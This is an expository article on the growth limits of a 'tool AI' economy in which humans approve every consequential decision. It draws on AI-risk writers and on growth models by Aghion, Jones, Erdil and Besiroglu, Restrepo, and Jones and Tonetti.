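# How fast could an economy grow if AI stayed a tool and people approved every decision?

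## What is a tool AI economy with a human in every decision?

In a tool AI economy, artificial intelligence does much of the work, but people make every consequential decision. Tool AI assists people and takes no consequential action unless a person decides it should, while autonomous AI works and makes decisions without a person's approval. The difference depends more on permission than on ability, so the same system can be a tool in one firm and run autonomously in another.

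Economists and AI researchers care about the difference because of forecasts of explosive growth, in which world output grows by about 30 percent a year or more, roughly ten times recent rates. These forecasts assume that AI takes over production and research entirely, including the judgement people now supply. If people must still direct the AI and approve what it does, everything the economy makes still takes human time, and nobody can manufacture more of that. How fast the economy could then grow depends first of all on what people have to approve.

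### What the approval rule requires

The approval rule requires a person to approve every consequential decision. People commonly read "a human in every decision" in three ways, which take very different amounts of human time. For example, a firm might hand an AI system 400 supplier invoices to pay.

Under action approval, the strict form of the rule, the system prepares 400 payments and a person releases each one. If the number of invoices grows tenfold, so does the number of approvals.

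Under plan-and-result approval, the looser form, a person sets the goal, approves the method (which checks to run, how to handle a mismatch) and signs off the finished batch before the money is sent. In between, the system takes hundreds of steps that no person sees. Human work then grows with the number of projects, and a single project can become very large.

Sampling with a veto partly gives up the rule that a person approves every decision. A person looks at perhaps 20 of the 400 payments and can stop the run, but the other 380 go out on the AI's decision. As the number of payments grows, the firm can check a smaller share of them, so human time need not grow.

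The European Commission's expert group on AI drew similar distinctions in 2019, which appear in *Human Agency and Oversight*. It defined "human-in-the-loop" as the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle, and added that this "in many cases is neither possible nor desirable". The definition requires less than action approval, because a person can have the ability to intervene without approving anything. "Human-on-the-loop" means intervention at the design stage and monitoring afterwards, which is close to sampling. The law firm Pinsent Masons describes the group's third term, "human in command", as the ability to oversee the whole activity, to decide when to use the system at all and to override it.

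*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) offers a finer scale. It sorts AI agents (systems that act through software tools as well as answering questions) by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. It treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so a very capable agent still has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. Action approval matches the operator level, where the agent acts on its suggestions only after the user agrees. Plan-and-result approval sits around the collaborator and consultant levels, where the user reviews a plan and asks for changes. The label "approver" can mislead, because at that level, as the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) restates it, the agent asks for approval only in specified risk scenarios and decides everything else itself. That meets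 the approval rule only if the specified scenarios include every consequential decision.

The human time needed therefore depends on which decisions count as "consequential". Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls, single actions such as running a command or sending a message, that customers' software had made through the company's models. Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified them, and only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. A rule that covered only irreversible acts would apply to fewer than one action in a hundred and take little human time. But reversible acts can matter too. For example, a firm that corrects a wrong price within a day has still lost a day's sales. Software engineering made up nearly half of the sample, and programmers can undo most of what they do, so the irreversible share would probably be higher in medicine or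 construction.

### Where the idea comes from, and who doubts it

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, brought the term "tool AI" into debates about AI risk. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, explained why GiveWell would not recommend a charity devoted to the dangers of superhuman AI. He objected, among other things, that the charity overlooked the difference between tools and agents. A tool calculates which action would do best on some measure and reports the result, whereas an agent makes the same calculation and then takes the action. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver to follow it, change a setting or ignore it. Karnofsky argued that programmers can usually leave out the step of taking the action, and that a highly capable AI in tool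 mode would be extraordinarily useful and far safer. He expected people to drop some checks, at least in data collection, once experience had shown that the steps worked.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) describes advanced AI as a wide supply of services and objects to picturing it as a single mind pursuing its own goals. These services can include agents, which he calls "a class of service-providing products" (quoted in the EA Forum's *Comprehensive AI Services*), but he denies that progress needs them.

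The later proposals are political. Max Tegmark's *Why we should build Tool AI, not AGI* (2024), a talk at the Web Summit in Lisbon, contrasted tool AI with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that outperforms people at virtually all tasks. Tegmark is an MIT professor and president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced technology. Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024) quotes him calling AGI "unnecessary, undesirable and preventable".

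Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and the same institute's executive director, makes the case at length in *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025). He treats AGI as the overlap of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and wants governments to block systems that combine all three, partly through caps on computing power. Systems outside the overlap can count as tool AI, including some that run alone, such as an auction-bidding bot. In *Engineering the future*, the essay's ninth chapter, he asks that people stay centrally involved and delegate no key decision, and that any autonomy a system has come with a numerical guarantee limiting what it can do. He thinks humanity "may lose surprisingly little" this way, though he grants that cures for disease would take longer and counts that as a real loss. He argues from examples, noting that physics already has physicists and that medicine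 has researchers who want better instruments. These examples are a fair reason to expect large gains from tools, but they don't show how large the gains could get before the experts run short of time.

None of these writers asks for people to approve every AI action throughout an economy. Karnofsky's tool mode comes closest, and even he foresaw that it would be loosened. The strict rule is best read as a limiting case that shows the most that keeping people in charge could slow growth.

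Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, doubts that AI would stay a tool. His first argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* is economic. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps come to take up most of the time. If a person overseeing a trading algorithm accounts for half the delay in each decision, the algorithm can never run more than twice as fast, however fast the rest of the process becomes. So the better the AI, the more a firm gains by removing the person. His example is "advanced chess", in which people played with the help of chess programs. At first the grandmasters chose most of the moves. Later, players mainly picked among the programs' suggestions, and from about 2007 human mistakes, even slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games. He also argues that agents will be more intelligent. An agent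 can always behave as a tool by declining to act, so it should do at least as well as one, and an agent that can choose its own data and experiments will learn more.

Trading is an extreme case because a moment's delay can lose the whole profit. In most work the AI can do other tasks while an approval waits in a queue, so the limit is the total hours of human attention available, which is looser than the delay on any one decision. Gwern also accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the spread of agents, but he claims the pressure towards them never goes away. A rule that bound every competitor would stop firms from undercutting each other by dropping approval, but the potential gain from dropping it would remain. That gain is the forgone output, which is the output lost by keeping AI a tool instead of letting it act autonomously.

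### The growth terms

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of all the final goods and services an economy produces in a year, and economists measure growth as the yearly percentage change in GDP after inflation. Because growth compounds, an economy growing 2 percent a year doubles in 35 years, while one growing 30 percent a year doubles in 2.6 years and reaches about 9,700 times its starting size in 35.

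Total factor productivity (TFP) growth is the part of economic growth that doesn't come from more workers or more equipment. Suppose output grows 2 percent in a year while hours worked rise 0.6 percent and the stock of capital rises 1.8 percent. If labour earns two-thirds of national income and capital one-third, the extra hours account for 0.4 points of growth and the extra capital for 0.6, which leaves 1 point of TFP growth. An AI tool that helps the same staff do more with the same equipment raises TFP, while a new data centre counts as capital.

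A level effect raises output once, while a growth effect permanently raises the rate at which output grows. If tool AI lets the economy produce 50 percent more and firms take ten years to adopt it, an economy that would otherwise grow 2 percent a year grows about 6 percent a year for that decade. Growth then returns to 2 percent, and output stays 50 percent above its old path. A growth effect that permanently raised the rate from 2 to 3 percent would put output only 10 percent above the old path after ten years. It would take about 42 years to match the 50 percent gain, but the gap would keep widening after that. While a level effect is under way, it is hard to tell from a growth effect. A tenfold level effect spread over nine years would produce growth of a little over 30 percent a year, enough to count as explosive, before growth fell back to 2 percent.

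What people's approval does to growth turns largely on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If the price of AI drafting falls 1 percent relative to human checking, and firms respond by using half a percent more drafting per check, the elasticity is 0.5. An economy with just these two tasks shows what the number does. Let output be

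Y = (½D^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where D is the quantity of drafts, C the quantity of checks, and the elasticity equals 1/(1 − ρ). Start with one unit of each, so that output is 1. Then let AI multiply the drafts while people do no more checking than before.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 100 times the drafts | Output with 10,000 times the drafts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (every draft needs its own check) | 1 | 1 |
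| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 |

When the elasticity is below one, drafting and checking are both essential, and the scarce one is a weak link, an essential task that limits total output however abundant the others become. At 0.5, for example, unlimited drafting at most doubles output. The same calculation gives Gwern's ceiling of two for the trading desk, where half of the job speeds up without limit and the other half does not. At an elasticity of one or above, there is no ceiling, because enough drafting can make up for any shortage of checking.

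Action approval sets the elasticity of substitution between AI actions and approvals at zero by law, because more of one may not replace the other. Output can still rise if people learn to check faster or if each check covers more valuable work. In the table's economy, doubling the number of checks doubles each ceiling. When the elasticity is below one, abundant AI therefore raises the level of output, but lasting growth can't exceed growth in people's capacity to check.

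### Present practice

The approval rule would take back permissions that many firms have already given AI. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask users to approve each action by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August new sessions on its individual and team plans would start with an automated check in place of the user's approval. By Anthropic's count, users had been approving 97 percent of requests for single actions, though they rejected 39 percent of the agent's plans. In a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers by Illumio, a security vendor, 70 percent said they now let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (2026). The same outlet's *87% say their AI controls need to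 work better* (2026) covered a poll of 3,600 managers at large companies, more than half of whom described AI that acts within set rules without routine review or finishes whole processes with no human approval. These are managers' beliefs about their own teams, and other surveys show more caution. Plumb's *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (2026) reported that the share of agent-using firms that let AI change live systems on automated checks alone, or planned to within a year, fell from 75 percent in July to 56 percent in August. Only 10 percent of organisations let agents decide across several business functions without a person's agreement, according to a Tata Consultancy Services study of more than 1,300 executives, covered by the Russian trade site Sostav in *Only 10% of companies allow AI agents to make decisions without human involvement*.

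## Why do forecasts of explosive growth depend on full automation?

Growth today is slow because machines need people to work with them, and the number of people grows slowly. Economists often write output as

Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α),

where K is capital, L is labour, A is the level of technology and α is capital's share of income, about one-third. If firms double their capital while the workforce stays the same, output rises by only 26 percent, because the extra machines have too few people to run them. Each further machine adds less than the one before. Eventually all new investment goes on replacing worn-out equipment, and any further growth has to come from better technology or more workers.

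AI that could do every job would remove this limit. Computers and robots would do the work of people, and firms could build more of them out of their profits. Doubling the capital stock would then double the workforce too, so output would double and pay for twice as much investment. Returns to capital would stop diminishing. Some of the AI workers would also do research, and every factory can use a new idea at once, unlike a machine. An economy with twice the machines, twice the workers and better ideas would produce more than twice as much, so growth would speed up with each round of reinvestment.

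### The conditions for a singularity

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, puts this mechanism into equations and distinguishes two kinds of explosion. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite on any given date. In a Type II explosion, or singularity, output becomes infinite by a fixed date. No real economy could do that, so the result means only that growth accelerates until something outside the model stops it. *Economic growth under transformative AI*, by Trammell and Korinek, surveys models of both kinds, along with others in which AI permanently raises growth to a new steady rate or lowers it.

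A Type I explosion follows if AI does all the work of producing goods while technology improves at a steady rate g. Output is then simply Y = A·K. If society invests a share s of its output and a share δ of its capital wears out each year, output grows at the rate

g_Y = g + s·A − δ,

which rises as A rises. The acceleration can be slow. Suppose that a unit of capital yields a third of a unit of output a year, that society invests 25 percent of output, that 5 percent of capital wears out and that technology improves by 1.5 percent a year. Growth then starts at about 5 percent and reaches 30 percent only when A has quadrupled, which takes more than 90 years. For growth to become explosive sooner, AI workers have to be cheap or technology has to improve faster.

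Technology does improve faster if AI also takes over research. When AI does all of it, new ideas arrive at the rate

dA/dt = K·A^φ,

where φ measures how much the ideas we already have help in finding new ones. It is negative if the easy discoveries come first and leave harder ones behind. Because K grows along with A, the equation behaves much like dA/dt = A^(1+φ), and a positive φ produces a singularity at the date 1/(φ·A₀^φ), where A₀ is the starting level of technology. With φ equal to 1, for example, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes ten years, the next takes five, and infinitely many fit into twenty. People still make all the goods in this version, and output explodes anyway because the ideas that multiply their work do. If φ is zero or negative, growth does not accelerate. Aghion and colleagues think low values plausible, since the evidence suggests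 that innovation is getting harder. An AI researcher might master far more of what is already known than any person could, but it would have to find new ideas among the same undiscovered ones.

Their third example seems to contradict the claim that an explosion needs full automation, because people keep part of the work in both production and research. Goods follow Y = A^σ·K^α·L^(1−α) and ideas follow dA/dt = K^β·S^λ·A^φ. Here S is a fixed number of human researchers, λ is how much their work contributes, α is the share of production tasks that machines do, β is the share of research tasks that machines do, and σ is how strongly ideas raise output. A singularity occurs if

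γ = [σ/(1−α)] · [β/(1−φ)] > 1.

The first fraction is the percentage by which capital eventually grows when ideas improve by 1 percent, and the second is the percentage by which ideas improve when capital grows by 1 percent. Their product is the size of a gain after one trip round the loop, relative to the initial gain. If it is above 1, each gain leads to a larger one. With α, β and φ all equal to one-half, γ is 2σ, so any σ above one-half is enough, although people still do half of all production and research. In his annotated copy of the chapter by Aghion and colleagues, Charles Jones marks a wrong step in the original proof and points to a correct one by Philip Trammell, so the condition stands.

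The example assumes an elasticity of substitution of one between tasks, so a fixed number of people does not cap output. Aghion and colleagues state that when the elasticity is below one, machines must take over every task before growth can explode. Action approval has an elasticity of zero, so it rules out this kind of singularity.

When the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one, growth can stay ordinary even with almost complete automation. In one of their simulations, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, so the share left to people shrinks towards zero. Growth settles at about 2 percent a year, and workers still earn about two-thirds of national income. The few tasks that people still do become ever more expensive relative to the rest. This is the Baumol effect, in which activities with slow productivity growth rise in price and take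 up a growing share of spending. Jones (2026), in *AI and Our Economic Future*, gives a historical parallel. People have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as they did in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times as productive. He thinks it distinctly possible that automating intelligence will speed up growth, but expects weak links to slow the acceleration.

### Three routes to 30 percent, and nine objections

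In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated how likely these possibilities were. The two researchers, who worked at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, described three ways AI workers could produce growth of 30 percent a year.

One route to explosive growth is the loop between output and ideas. Estimates for the US economy suggest that 1 percent more research input eventually raises total factor productivity by about 0.32 percent. If AI does all the research, growth then accelerates as long as the exponent on capital is above 0.68, which means that doubling all machines and AI workers must raise output by at least 60 percent. A full set of AI workers should meet this condition easily, since copying every factory along with its workforce ought to come close to doubling output. With partial automation, and an elasticity of substitution between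 tasks of one, AI would need to do 68 percent of production tasks if it did all research, or 84 percent if it did half. Capital's present share of income, about a third, is far below both figures.

The second route needs no new ideas, only enough cheap AI workers. Growth passes 30 percent a year if one AI worker costs no more than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is again the share of output that society invests. Erdil and Besiroglu put the cost at about $15,000, based on the chip prices of the time and an estimate that a human brain does about 10^15 operations a second. An investment rate of 20 percent would then be enough, and Western countries have historically managed that. But if the brain does ten times as much computing, which is at the upper end of the estimates they use, society would have to invest its entire output, and they thought explosive growth unlikely at those prices. However,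 they also noted that the price of computing was halving about every two and a half years, so a tenfold gap would close in a little over eight years.

Both routes assume that the number of AI workers can grow without matching growth in the number of people, but the third doesn't. If AI does most tasks at almost no cost and people move to the fraction f that remains, output rises by a factor of f^((1−ρ)/ρ), where ρ sets the elasticity as it did for drafting and checking. With an elasticity of 0.5 and a tenth of tasks left to people, output rises a hundredfold. This is a one-time rise, but if it happens within about 17 years, growth averages at least 30 percent a year until it ends. Erdil and Besiroglu rate this argument as the weakest of the three. Nobody knows how large f would be, and the gain could spread out over many decades. The formula also assumes unlimited AI input on every task that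 AI takes over, but they estimated that the world's computers at the time could run at most about 100 million simulated workers.

They then weighed nine objections and judged how likely each was to prevent explosive growth.

| Objection | Their main reply | Chance that it blocks explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation holds back the training or use of AI | The gains give governments and firms strong reasons to repeal or evade it | Unlikely |
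| Land, energy or capital runs short | Even without better efficiency, there is room for roughly a hundredfold expansion | Unlikely |
| AI takes over tasks too slowly | The last tasks bring the largest gains, so growth comes late but fast | Unlikely |
| AI is too unreliable to work without people | It would take a large share of human tasks and a very low elasticity | Unlikely |
| Statistics miss the growth | GDP estimates have not been systematically wrong, and agencies would adapt | Unlikely |
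| Research turns out harder than expected | Growing numbers of AI workers could be enough without it | Very unlikely |
| People prefer goods and services made by people | Reserving a quarter of tasks for people still allows output to rise about eightfold | Very unlikely |
| Earlier technologies didn't speed growth up | None of them could replace labour in general | Very unlikely |
| Physics limits output | The relevant limits are still several orders of magnitude away | Very unlikely |

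They thought explosive growth this century was about as likely as not if AI becomes able to do nearly all work. They considered a probability below 20 percent unreasonably low. They warned against multiplying the nine judgements together, because many of the objections depend on the same unknown, the elasticity of substitution.

Two of the objections Erdil and Besiroglu consider describe something close to an approval rule. One is regulation, such as laws that bar AI from courtrooms or hospitals unless people supervise it. They call the result an "artificial bottleneck", and their reply is mostly about whether such laws could last. Britain banned the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery during the Industrial Revolution, but smugglers got around the bans until Parliament repealed them in the 1840s. Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI rules to hold about as imperfectly as nuclear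 arms control, because evading them would bring both money and military power. That is a good reason to doubt that an approval rule would survive everywhere for decades, but it doesn't show that growth would be fast if one did.

If people distrust AI enough to keep the key decisions for themselves, their decision-making could become the bottleneck. Erdil and Besiroglu treat this as equivalent to leaving some tasks unautomated, and they find it quite plausible that explosive growth would fail if people kept 25 percent of tasks and the elasticity were one-third. Yet they use the same two values when discussing people's taste for human work, and there they conclude that growth would still be explosive if the change took less than a decade. Both statements can hold, because the eightfold rise in output that these values imply averages 30 percent a year only if it takes about eight years or less.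 If people kept approving every decision, whether growth ever reached 30 percent would therefore depend on how much output could rise in total and how quickly firms could bring that about.

### Growth before automation is complete

Economists have also simulated the path to full automation, and in some simulations growth is very fast well before automation is complete. Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) ranks tasks by complexity and lets machines take over increasingly complex ones. If complexity has no upper limit and enough of the work is very complex, people always have something to do and wages can rise forever. If it has a limit, machines reach it and wages collapse. In the baseline scenario for AGI, growth is about 18 percent a year and wages fall by about 85 percent, though everyone who wants a job keeps one. Full automation therefore doesn't guarantee growth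 of 30 percent. An approval rule would resemble the case in which machines never reach the last tasks, except that the law would stop them rather than the difficulty of the work.

*GATE* (2025) documents an Epoch AI simulation that links spending on AI to the whole economy. Investment buys computing power and pays for research into better chips and software. As effective computing power grows, AI can do a larger share of tasks, and the extra output pays for further investment. In a review of the model, the economist Ben Golub said its "digital workers" turn labour into something that can be accumulated through investment, while tasks that depend on one another hold growth back.

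The default run reportedly gives growth above 20 percent a year when AI does about a third of tasks. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports a more cautious run, which assumes that developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, that investors are unsure how far automation will go, and that displaced workers have trouble moving to other tasks. In that run, growth is 12 percent, about the peak rate of the East Asian economies in the twentieth century, when AI does 40 percent of tasks, and it becomes explosive only around full automation.

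Neither figure requires explosive growth that feeds on itself. In Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, with an elasticity of 0.5, handing a third of tasks to practically free AI raises output 2.25 times. Spread over four years, that is growth of about 22 percent a year. Handing over 40 percent raises output 2.8 times, which is 12 percent a year if it takes nine years. GATE is more elaborate than this formula, but the comparison shows that high growth at partial automation can be a one-time rise in output that happens quickly. The last tasks to be automated matter so much because, at this elasticity, every halving of the share of tasks left to people quadruples output. Going from 2 percent to 1 percent therefore brings the same proportional gain as going from all tasks to half of them.

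In *GATE*, the speed of the transition depends on investment, and investment depends on the payoff at the end. A single planner chooses investment to give households the most consumption over time. The share of tasks open to AI rises by the same amount with each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training, from an initial level up to 100 percent. An optional setting makes investors uncertain about this path at first, but the true path still leads to full automation. A law that permanently reserved approval for people would remove the most valuable part of the payoff, so investors would probably spend less on AI from the start, and early growth would be slower too. Leaving out productivity gains that don't come from AI lowers the model's growth rates, while using a planner who counts every benefit of research raises them, because such a planner invests more than competing firms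 would.

If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one, explosive growth can therefore last only if AI does every essential task. Growth could still reach 20 percent or more for a few years without full automation.

### Loops that run on data and on AI research

AI systems learn partly from records of how people do their work, so ordinary business can speed up automation. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) model this feedback loop in *Data-Driven Automation*. In their model, performing a task produces data that makes machines better at it. As machines become more productive, firms use them more and collect more data, which can also improve performance on related tasks.

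In the simplest version of the model, the stock of capital is fixed and data about one task doesn't help with any other. Whether machines take over everything depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks and on η, which measures how quickly extra data stops improving a machine's work. If the elasticity is at most 1/η, the economy moves towards full automation. If it is higher, capital can crowd into a few tasks with plenty of data while people keep the others. Weak links therefore play the opposite of their usual role, because when tasks can't replace one another, firms have to keep doing the ones machines are bad at, and data on those tasks accumulates until machines can do them. If data spills over widely enough between tasks, full automation follows whatever the elasticity.

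This takeover is slow at the end because the share of tasks done by people falls as a power law, so each further reduction takes longer than the last. For example, if people did 10 percent of tasks in year 10 and their share halved every time the elapsed time doubled, they would do 5 percent in year 20 and 2.5 percent in year 40. Firms would keep people in these jobs, even where machines could do the work, because people would cost less than the computing power needed to replace them.

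Once firms can also build more capital, Farboodi and colleagues find that growth explodes in finite time, even if tasks are poor substitutes for one another, extra data helps less and less, and capital wears out quickly. The result assumes that machines and people are perfect substitutes within each task, so enough data and capital can replace the person in any of them. An approval rule breaks that assumption, but only for the task of approval. It also creates a lot of data about approval, because every request leaves a record of what a person accepted or refused. In an economy like this one, AI would learn to do the approvers' job from those records, and eventually people would keep the job only because the law required it.

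A related loop occurs in AI research, where AI helps build better AI. Cunningham and colleagues found in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026) that such loops are not yet strong enough to sustain themselves. In terms of the γ condition, each round of improvement still sets off a smaller one. If that is right, an approval rule adopted now would at first slow growth only a little through this channel, but would slow it more as the loops got stronger.

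### Approval as a bottleneck by decree

Whether a task left to people limits growth depends on the kind of task. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, calls work a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when the amount of that work, or the value of one more unit of it, does too. Work is supplementary if output can keep growing while people do a fixed amount of it and its price stays within bounds. His examples of bottlenecks include energy production, science, logistics and decision making. Those of supplementary work include hospitality, customer support, literature and judicial work, though he stresses that both lists are only illustrations.

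Restrepo then assumes that AI can do every kind of work at some finite cost in computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. AI ends up doing all the bottleneck work, because an economy that left any of it to people alone would soon run short of it. Some supplementary work may stay with people for good. In the case where all work is a bottleneck, output becomes

Y = A·(Q + H),

where Q is the stock of computing power and H is human work, measured by the computing power it saves. Before AGI, people and machines multiplied each other's output. Now people only add to it, and their share of income falls towards zero. Output grows as fast as computing power does.

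If AI also does the science, growth is 1 + 1/β times as fast, where β here measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With β equal to 3 and computing power growing 25 percent a year, output grows 33 percent a year. Restrepo finds no singularity because he takes the growth of computing power as given, whereas Aghion and colleagues let the economy reinvest its output in more capital. But a steady 33 percent is still explosive growth by the usual definition, so his result is no reason to expect slow growth.

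Approval doesn't fit neatly into either of his categories. It is a form of decision making, which he lists as a bottleneck, but it also looks like judicial work, which he lists as supplementary. Which category it belongs to would hardly matter for growth in his economy, because AI would take over approval if it were a bottleneck, and people could keep it without holding anything else back if it were supplementary.

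An approval rule closes off both possibilities. No amount of computing power can legally replace a person's approval, so approval no longer has the finite computing cost that Restrepo assumes for all work. And since nothing consequential may go ahead without it, the rest of the economy cannot grow and leave it behind. Let X be the value of the work that AI has ready, N the number of approvals people can give and v the value of the work that each approval covers. Then

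Y = min(X, v·N).

If v is fixed, output cannot exceed v·N however large X becomes, so it can grow without limit only if N does. The approvals meet Restrepo's definition of a bottleneck, even though the technology could do without them. Courts do not limit growth in this way because few transactions need a judge, whereas an approval rule would require a judgement on every consequential one. Restrepo remarks that half of the population could stop working in his AGI economy without being missed, but under action approval, output would fall by half if half of the approvers stopped.

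Under the looser form of the rule, v can rise, so output can grow while the number of approvals stays the same. Approval is still a bottleneck by Restrepo's definition, because an hour of an approver's time becomes more valuable as projects grow. Approval is supplementary only if work can go ahead without it, as when people check a sample of decisions and can veto them.

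## How far can output rise when approval is the only task left to people?

How far output can rise under plan-and-result approval depends on what share of the economy's spending initially goes to approval and how well extra AI work makes up for scarce human attention.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) give a formula for calculating the ceiling on output from these two quantities. They apply it to software and office work, but it also fits an economy in which people's only task is to approve what AI proposes.

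### An economy of essential tasks

In their model, total output is

Y = Z·[Σ αᵢ·Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)),

where Yᵢ is the amount of task i that the economy does, αᵢ is the importance of that task and Z is general efficiency. From here on, σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. When σ is below one, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so a task's term in the sum shrinks as the economy does more of it. With σ at 0.3, doubling the amount of a task cuts its term by about 80 percent. An infinite amount cuts it to zero. The task then no longer holds anything back, but that is all the good it can do.

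Machines or people can do each task, and firms use whichever produces more of it per dollar. An approval rule amounts to setting machines' productivity at approval to zero.

Jones and Tonetti first use the model to explain past growth. A firm hands a task to machines at the point where machines and people cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because machines keep improving faster than people. This gives

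TFP growth = baseline + (capital's share of income) × (machine improvement − human improvement),

where the baseline is the rate at which people get better at their tasks plus any general gain in efficiency. In American private business, output per worker, adjusted for labour's share of income, grew 2.3 percent a year between 1950 and 2023. Machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, which concentrated workers on fewer tasks. With σ at 0.3, that alone accounts for 1.7/0.7, or 2.4 points of the growth. The baseline is therefore about −0.1 percent a year, so people hardly improved at the tasks they kept. Machines improved at least 3.6 points a year faster.

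The data already exclude the effect of rising education. Jones and Tonetti think a college graduate today would probably be only slightly better than a 1950 graduate at inverting a matrix without a computer.

They also calculate that if machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks after 1950, at least 87 percent of TFP growth would have disappeared. The economy overcame its weak links by handing them to machines, and an approval rule would forbid doing that with approval.

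The measure of automation is the weak point in this history. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks in each industry and estimate to what extent machines did them in each decade. They call the measurement "heroic". If the true automation rate was half their estimate, the baseline could be as high as 1.1 percent a year, and the gap between machines and people could be close to zero.

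### Unlimited AI and a fixed number of approvers

Now divide the economy into approval and everything else, and let h be the share of all costs that goes on approval. In a competitive market, a task's share of costs equals its share of the sum inside the brackets. Approval therefore contributes h of the sum and everything else contributes 1 − h. If AI multiplies everything else by m while people do the same amount of approving, output changes by the factor

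[h + (1−h)·m^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

As m grows without limit, the part containing m disappears and the factor becomes

(1/h)^(σ/(1−σ)).

Jones and Tonetti use the same formula to estimate how much output would rise if productivity in particular kinds of work became infinite. Software is about 2 percent of the American economy, and with σ at 0.3, unlimited software would raise output by less than 1 percent. Unlimited cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy, would raise it by 18 percent. In a talk in May 2026, Jones said that making 17 of a chain's 20 links infinitely strong can have modest effects. If the links stand for tasks with equal shares of costs, the formula gives a 2.3-fold rise in output.

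Output can rise much more than that if approval is the only task left to people. If approval takes 5 percent of costs and σ is 0.3, unlimited AI raises output to 3.6 times its starting level. The table shows how this economy would approach its ceiling if AI's output on every other task grew 30 percent a year and the amount of approval stayed the same. These figures come from putting the values into the formula, and Jones and Tonetti did not calculate them.

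| Year | AI output on all other tasks | Total output | Approvers' share of income | Growth rate at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 5% | 28% |
| 2.6 | 2 | 1.8 | 21% | 23% |
| 6.1 | 5 | 3.1 | 69% | 8% |
| 8.8 | 10 | 3.5 | 92% | 2% |
| No limit | No limit | 3.6 | 100% | 0% |

A tenfold increase in AI's productivity brings the economy within 4 percent of the ceiling it would reach with infinitely productive AI. Growth starts out nearly explosive but returns to an ordinary rate within nine years, even though AI is still improving at 30 percent a year.

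The slowdown is an example of the Baumol effect. An economy's growth rate is an average of the growth rates of its activities, weighted by how much people spend on each. As AI work becomes abundant, its share of spending falls sharply, and the slow growth of approval increasingly determines the average. Aghion and colleagues write that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

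Radiology shows a mild version of this. In his May talk, Jones recalled that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists than in 2016, and they earn more. Jones says this is because radiologists also do other work, which becomes more valuable as machines speed up the reading of scans.

### When everyone becomes an approver

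In the table, an approver's pay rises about 64-fold by the time AI's output has grown tenfold. That would draw people from other jobs into approval, especially since AI would be doing those jobs for almost nothing. The ceiling on output would rise with the amount of approving they did.

Suppose that people did all the work at the start. Approval then took a share h of their time, and moving everyone into it multiplies the amount of approval by 1/h. Multiplying the earlier ceiling by this factor gives

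(1/h)^(1/(1−σ)).

Jones and Tonetti derive the same exponent for an economy in which people are equally productive at every task. Erdil and Besiroglu use the same formula for the gain from cheap AI workers, with σ in place of ρ.

Amdahl's law is the special case in which σ is zero. For example, a report might take one person 20 hours, including one hour for approval. If AI does the other 19 hours of work instantly, the person can approve 20 reports in 20 hours, so output rises by a factor of 1/h, or 20. This gain depends entirely on the person spending the freed hours on approval. Someone who still approved for only one hour would finish only one report. The earlier formula also gives no gain in that case, because its exponent is zero when σ is zero.

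| Approval's share of costs | Same amount of approving, σ = 0.3 | Same amount of approving, σ = 0.5 | Everyone approves, σ = 0 (Amdahl's law) | Everyone approves, σ = 0.3 | Everyone approves, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.0 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 |
| 10% | 2.7 | 10 | 10 | 27 | 100 |
| 5% | 3.6 | 20 | 20 | 72 | 400 |
| 1% | 7.2 | 100 | 100 | 720 | 10,000 |

The ceilings in the three right-hand columns are too high for a modern economy, where about a third of income already goes to machines. If approval takes 5 percent of costs and all labour takes 67 percent, moving everyone into approval multiplies the labour spent on it by about 13, compared with 20 in an economy where labour is the only cost. The ceilings in the 5 percent row then fall to about 13, 48 and 267.

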